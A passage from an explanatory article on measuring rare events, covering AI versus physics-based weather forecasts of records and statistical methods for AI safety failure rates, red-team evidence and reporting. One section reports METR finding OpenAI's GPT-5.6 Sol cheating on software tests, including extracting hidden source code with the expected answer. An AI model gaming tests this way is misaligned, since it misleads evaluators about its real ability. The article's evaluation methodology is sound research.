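The dispute over averages doesn't apply to ensembles, but a better score can still come from fewer false alarms or better forecasts of real records. Van Velthoven and colleagues used the threshold-weighted score to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble for 2022. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold records. For wind, three of the AI ensembles scored 16% to 19% better and the fourth scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage for heat was 2% to 10%.

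WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the physics ensemble on heat two days ahead, but about 99% of that gain came from cases without a record. When a record did occur, its overall forecast was 3% worse on the unweighted score. Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but it doesn't show that the model forecasts records better. For the other three AI ensembles, a little over half of the gain came from cases without a record. The evidence is stronger for cold records, because WeatherNext 2's penalty was about half the physics ensemble's on those that beat the old record by a wide margin.

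### Adjusting the physics ensemble

Weather services usually post-process an ensemble, in the meteorologist's sense, before they publish it. Wessel and colleagues therefore also tested the physics ensemble after a common correction called ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. It replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ depend on the ensemble's own mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

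$$\mu = a + b\,m + \text{seasonal term}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma + \delta s^2$$

They estimated the coefficients separately for each grid cell and lead time from forecasts for 2018 and 2019, then applied them to the 2022 forecasts. The first equation corrects forecasts that are regularly too warm or too cool, and the second corrects ensembles whose members are too alike.

A small correction can greatly change the forecast probability of a record. Suppose the ensemble has a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the old record is 40°C. A bell curve with those values gives a 2% chance of breaking it. If past forecasts were half a degree too cool and the standard deviation should have been 1.6°C, the corrected forecast gives a 17% chance.

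| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records that occurred per 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | – | 148 |
| Physics with EMOS | 9–16% | 14% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 97 |

The first column covers all lead times, and the other two are for three days ahead. With EMOS, the share of records above every ensemble member is about the same as for the AI ensembles. But this measure is calculated only on days when a record occurred, so it has the same weakness as the record-day error in the invented example. A wide enough forecast will include almost any record, along with many record temperatures that never occur.

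EMOS overcorrects in this way. For every 100 records that occurred, the raw physics ensemble forecast about 68 and the adjusted one about 139. Wessel and colleagues suggest that a bell curve gives too much probability to temperatures far above normal. The adjusted ensemble's Brier score is 14% better than the raw ensemble's, but WeatherNext 2's is about 12% better than the adjusted ensemble's, and WeatherGen's about 8% better. The adjusted ensemble trails partly because the Brier score penalizes its extra false alarms. A correction with a more realistic tail might narrow the gap, and weather services use more elaborate methods than EMOS.

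### Adjusting the AI forecasts too

In the comparison above, only the physics ensemble received a correction. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), applied the same correction to single-value forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The correction turns each forecast into a probability distribution based on what happened after similar forecasts, and a higher forecast can't produce a lower distribution. A model that always forecasts 3°C too low on hot days isn't penalized for this, because the correction treats its 37°C forecasts as 40°C.

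After this correction, the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The study covered temperature, wind, air pressure and rain in 2020, and the ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose to record levels. The single-value AI forecasts therefore seem to contain information about extremes that isn't apparent from their raw values. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same forecasts they scored, so the result is the best a correction could achieve. A weather service has to fit its correction to earlier years, which may include few or no local records.

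In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested a correction under realistic conditions. They ran forecasts from ECMWF's AI model through the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system without changing any settings. The system used only the previous 30 days to correct each forecast, and 569 weather stations supplied the observations. Accuracy improved about as much as it did for physics-based forecasts, and a blend of AI and physics-based forecasts was better than a blend of physics-based forecasts alone. The test covered about 16 weeks of ordinary weather, so it doesn't show whether the correction helps with record-breaking weather.

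### Heavy rain in the wrong place

Rain raises another scoring problem because storms are small. If a model forecasts a storm of the right size but 20 km from where it hits, a point-by-point score counts a false alarm at the forecast location and a miss at the actual one. A model that forecasts no storm gets only the miss. This double penalty favors coarse, smooth forecasts, and many AI forecasts are smooth.

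Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, reduced the penalty by treating all the forecast values around a weather station as an ensemble and applying the threshold-weighted score to it. They compared GraphCast with HRRR, an American physics-based model with a 3 km grid, over 32 months. The thresholds for extreme rain were roughly the wettest 1% and 0.1% of six-hour periods. The ranking depended on the size of the area around each station, and enlarging it affected HRRR's scores for extremes more than GraphCast's. When the two models' areas were nearly equal in size, HRRR was better for extreme rain only at short lead times. The comparison covered forecasts up to two days ahead.

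### Which data count as the real weather

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so all these global comparisons rely on reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. The two most common are ERA5, which uses one older model version throughout, and the starting conditions of HRES, which come from a newer model with a finer grid. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

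The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking for temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a coarser version of the single-value comparison for 2020. In forecasts of the same heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all the models were checked against its own data. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of checking each model against the data closest to it, so their main comparison used both datasets. For wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed records with either dataset, which makes wind the most robust part of Zhang and colleagues' result.

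The ensemble results also depend on which dataset is used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES data, on which both AI ensembles had been trained. When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles had worse Brier scores than the physics ensemble for records three days ahead, but they were still better half a day later, when it was daytime over most of the world's land. In overall accuracy against ERA5, EMOS fitted to the HRES data was no better than the raw ensemble, while EMOS fitted to ERA5 beat both AI ensembles. Part of the measured skill therefore comes from learning the peculiarities of one reconstruction of the weather.

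Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both reconstructions use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. These results support the claim that AI ensembles forecast record heat better, but the advantage is smaller than in the main results. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

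The evidence for this advantage also comes from a single year, and a few large heatwaves can account for many of a year's records. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, so the comparison may not hold for the current version. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, and temperature records are plentiful. Tropical cyclones and extreme rain are rarer and more local, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones and rain more extreme than any in the historical record.

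## Checking and reporting a tail rate

The weather researchers could reverse the ranking of their models by changing which days they scored or which data they scored against. An evaluator of rare failures can check before publishing whether similar choices would change their result.

### Recomputing the result over a grid

In a multiverse analysis, the evaluator lists the choices that could reasonably have been made differently, computes the result for every combination of options, and reports all the results.

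In an invented example, the company with the medical chatbot wants to know whether a new version gives dangerous advice less often than the old one. It asks both versions the same 500 questions 20 times each, which gives 10,000 answers per version. It then scores the answers with two judges and two thresholds, and calculates both the share of answers that are dangerous and the share of questions that drew at least one dangerous answer.

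| Judge | Threshold | Answers, old | Answers, new | Questions, old | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| A | 0.5 | 0.30% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.16% | 0.09% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45% | 0.24% | 2.8% | 3.4% |

The judge and the threshold together change the share of dangerous answers at least fourfold, but they don't change which version looks safer. The unit does, because the new version gives fewer dangerous answers but gives them to more questions. Averaging the eight comparisons would hide this. The four rows also aren't four independent confirmations, since they all use the same answers. The company could report the grid like this:

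> With judge A and a threshold of 0.75, chosen in advance, 0.06% of the new version's answers were dangerous, compared with 0.10% for the old version. Across two judges and two thresholds, the new version's rate was 40% to 47% lower, but its share of questions that drew a dangerous answer was 14% to 33% higher, a difference of only one to three questions.

Real judges can be just as sensitive to their setup. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Zhang gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions and had it score six models on 400 harmful requests. The measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24 percentage points. The ranking of the six models was steadier, with about one of the 15 pairs changing order on average.

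A grid should also include a repeat run with nothing changed, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21% of the individual outcomes changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Switching to instructions that put accuracy first changed 27% of outcomes, so most of that change would have happened without the new instructions. The changes largely canceled out over 500 prompts, but they are less likely to in a count of ten failures, where a few borderline verdicts can move the rate by half.

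A repeatable judge isn't necessarily a better one. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, only 6% of outcomes changed on a repeat, but 42% differed from those of the default setup. Only human labels, not the grid, can show which setup is right.

### Fixing the choices in advance

An evaluator who computes many results can still present the most convenient one as the main result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) used 2,430 defensible configurations to test language models for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls later estimates toward it. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people typically show.

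Pre-registration limits this freedom because the evaluator publishes the choices before seeing the outcomes, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, wants evaluators to register the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria.

Evaluators of rare failures often can't choose a sensible threshold until they have seen some failures. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests registering in stages. An evaluator could use a pilot to choose the judge and the threshold, register them, and then collect new outputs for the main result.

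*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which researchers register an analysis and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune the analysis to that model. This works for testing a general claim about language models, but not for measuring the failure rate of an existing model.

A pre-registered choice can still be a bad one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a pre-registered study of how safety scores change when a model runs inside an agent program. After registering the study, Gringras realized that the items meant to test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't measure a safety property, so he added a replacement in an addendum and kept the original items as a control. The choice of scorer mattered even more, because a keyword search for refusals would have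 created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Registering that search in advance would not have prevented the errors. Gringras also describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

### Runs that don't fit the categories

Evaluators also need a rule for runs that crash, time out or succeed by cheating. The nonprofit METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to finish the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

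| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR drops the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The rule for counting odd runs can greatly change a measured time horizon when there are few long tasks, although the time horizon is not a rare-event rate. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model solves two of those five, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating runs are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. A rate of 40% suggests a time horizon below 16 hours, while the other two rates suggest a longer one.

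If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, dropping the runs where it cheated removes failures and makes it look more capable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping these runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure makes a model look less capable than it is if it could have solved the tasks honestly.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so the 11.3-hour estimate at least follows a rule that METR did not create for this model. METR published all three estimates and said that none was robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

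A tail rate can be sensitive to how crashed runs are counted. If 10 of 10,000 runs fail and another 30 crash before finishing, the failure rate is 0.1% if the crashed runs are excluded and 0.4% if they count as failures.

### Testing an estimator where failures are common

When failures are too rare to count, evaluators can test their estimation method on failures that are common enough to count. They might lower the threshold until one answer in 100 fails, then count about 200 failures in 20,000 answers. They can then apply the method to only 500 of those answers and compare its estimate with the rate from the full count. Repeating the test at one in 1,000 shows whether the error grows as failures become rarer.

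*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) runs a test of this kind. It uses ten trials per task to estimate the chance that a system will succeed 60 times in a row, then checks the estimates against 80 trials per task. Like the method Feng and colleagues tested, the simple method mistakenly treats each task's measured rate as exact, so it predicts certain success after ten successes in ten. Fitting one distribution to the success rates of all the tasks reduced the average error from 12 percentage points to 5.

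The simple method was better on two of the three datasets when the estimate didn't extrapolate beyond the number of trials observed. Evaluators therefore need to test a method on the kind of extrapolation they will use it for. Even then, a method that works for common failures may not work for rare ones. QLD's overestimates grew as tokens became rarer, and a mild failure may have different causes from a severe one.

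### Including the judge's errors in the interval

An interval that accounts only for uncertainty from sampling outputs can be far too narrow once the evaluator corrects for the judge's errors. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of a million answers, or 0.1%. Doctors find that it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags five of 10,000 harmless answers. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of 0.056%. An interval that treats the judge's error rates as exact runs from 0.049% to 0.063%.

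But five false flags in 10,000 are compatible with a false positive rate of 0.016% to 0.117%. The evaluator can simulate the effect of this uncertainty by drawing plausible values for the flagged share and both error rates, applying the formula, and repeating this thousands of times. With negative results set to zero, the middle 95% of the results runs from zero to about 0.09%. Another million answers would hardly narrow this interval, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the doctors' labels.

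The wider interval still accounts only for random variation in which answers the doctors labelled. It doesn't account for mistakes by the doctors, or for a judge that makes more errors on these answers than on the ones the doctors checked.

### Resampling by prompt

When answers to the same prompt tend to fail together, the bootstrap has to resample whole prompts instead of single answers. For the medical chatbot, the evaluator draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 answers to each. The evaluator then calculates the failure rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results.

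Suppose the chatbot's ten dangerous answers were split four, three, two and one across the four questions. Resampling by question then gives an interval of 0.01% to 0.22%, compared with 0.05% to 0.18% if the answers were independent. An evaluator comparing two versions of a chatbot should keep both versions' answers to each question together when resampling, as Yorke does with repeated runs, so that a difficult question affects both versions.

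The amount of clustering can also be expressed as a design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. In this example, $m$ is 20 and $\rho$ is about 0.1, so the design effect is about 3. The 10,000 answers are worth only about 3,400 independent ones.

Resampling is unreliable with only four failing questions, because it can draw failures only from those four and can't account for kinds of question the test missed. When clustering matters, Kaur recommends using a beta-binomial model and reporting the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval beside it.

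Developers often don't publish enough for outsiders to make these calculations. Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The company collected five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

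*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) warns that researchers typically report accuracy and F1 without any measure of uncertainty. The omission matters more as companies use such results to decide whether a model passes or fails.

### How much a clean result proves

A red-team test tries to provoke harmful behavior. Kaur argues that it can support a claim about safety in use only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs resemble real ones, and good behavior carries over to rewordings and new kinds of attack.

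To measure how much a clean result proves, Kaur compares an unacceptable failure rate, $p_u$, with an acceptable one, $p_s$. After $n$ independent prompts without a failure, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

For 520 prompts, the size of the popular AdvBench test set, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is 0.073, so a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable almost 14-fold. At these rates, even a result with one failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unacceptable model would fail about five times on average. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

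Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds by a target $\tau$ or less:

$$n \ge \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}, \qquad r=\frac{p_s}{p_u}$$

This approximation holds for rare failures. The target $\tau$ depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable before the test, $\tau$ is 0.01. If $r$ is one half, the test then needs about 900 clean prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1%, and about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

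Kaur applied this reasoning to eight public test sets with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. On seven of them, a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. At a 0.1% failure rate, that chance is at least 5% on all eight, and it is 59% on AdvBench. Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the test sets have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit uses assumed failure rates and the size of each test set, so it doesn't measure the quality of the prompts.

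The prompts may also be unrepresentative. Kaur compared test prompts with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found that prompts within a test set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and a jailbreak test should resemble attacks. Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

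An attempt by a skilled tester can reveal much more than a prompt from a fixed list. Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't break the model being tested, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall ninefold. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. An attack success rate doesn't show this difference, so Kaur wants testers to measure how often their procedure works on a model known to have the dangerous ability. A campaign of 100 attempts that build on each other counts as one trial.

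How much evidence a clean result provides also depends on the two rates being compared. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds that the model fails at that rate 14-fold when the acceptable rate is 0.5%, but about 185-fold when it is 0.001%. A report should therefore state both rates. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. This limit applies to direct sampling. Importance sampling can test for lower rates, provided the altered model produces every kind of failure that matters.

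### What current guidance covers

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST announced draft voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes practices in the draft for quantifying uncertainty, sharing results for individual test items and qualifying claims. The draft mentions worst-case behavior as a possible objective, but the Princeton researchers want the section on statistics to also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the range of severity, since an average can't distinguish harmless errors from a deleted database.

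The Princeton researchers also recommend repeating each task, and they use five runs in their own work. Five runs can show that an agent is inconsistent, but a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in them.

NIST's statistical publication from February recommends that evaluators state their assumptions and consider generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These models can give narrower intervals and show whether results vary more between questions or between repeated answers to the same question. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Mixed models are harder to use for rare failures. If only four of 500 questions ever draw a dangerous answer, evaluators can learn little from the data about how risk varies among the other 496, so the estimate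 depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published further advice in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and to document every change to the test and its effect. When failures are rare, a representative sample may contain too few of them to estimate what share the automated judge catches. The guidance excludes red-team tests, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and the interpretation of results, and most tail rates in AI safety fall under those exclusions.

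### When more analyses hide a clear result

A company could hide a high failure rate by adding a very lenient judge and an extreme threshold to its grid of post-processing choices. It could then report that the rate is "between 0% and 5%" and imply that nobody knows the true figure. Careful evaluators can also widen the range by accident. For example, including the keyword search from the jailbreak tests would widen it without adding any real uncertainty about how often the model helped.

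The range of results in a grid can't be treated as a confidence interval, or the share that support a conclusion as a probability. An analyst can double the number of results by adding a choice that makes no difference. Gringras planned a main analysis with 18 combinations and an exploratory one with 384, but having 21 times as many combinations doesn't make the exploratory analysis 21 times as convincing.

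These reasons justify keeping the grid small, but not publishing a single number. The grid should include only options that the evaluator would defend as the main analysis. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternatives in advance. When they all lead to the same conclusion, the report should say so plainly. For example, Waymo's injury rate was below the human rate under every benchmark. Kaur likewise calls it an "overcorrection" to conclude that safety tests are worthless because they have statistical problems.

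### What a report should state

Robotaxi researchers have the RAVE checklist, and Kaur proposes a 22-field template for red-team tests that find no failures. A shorter list covers most of what readers need to interpret a tail rate:

- **The definition of a failure, with the threshold and some borderline examples.** A small change in the definition can multiply a rare rate several times.
- **The exact number of failures and trials, in the same unit.** Readers can't calculate an interval from a percentage alone, or turn a share of prompts into a share of answers.
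- **The source of the inputs, any weights, and the number of attempts per input.** These determine whose experience the rate describes.
- **The judge's version, instructions and error rates, with the number of human labels behind them.** A flagged share could otherwise consist mostly of false alarms, and a rate of zero could mean that the judge misses everything.
- **An interval that allows for related answers and the judge's errors, or an upper limit if there were no failures.** A clean result from 300 trials is much weaker evidence than one from 30,000.
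- **The number of excluded or relabelled runs, and the result under each reasonable treatment.** There may be more odd runs than failures.
- **Which choices the evaluators fixed before seeing the outcomes, and which they changed afterwards.** Readers can then judge how much freedom the evaluators had to pick a favorable result.
- **The main result under a few defensible alternatives, and the choice that moves it most.** This shows readers which assumption to question first.
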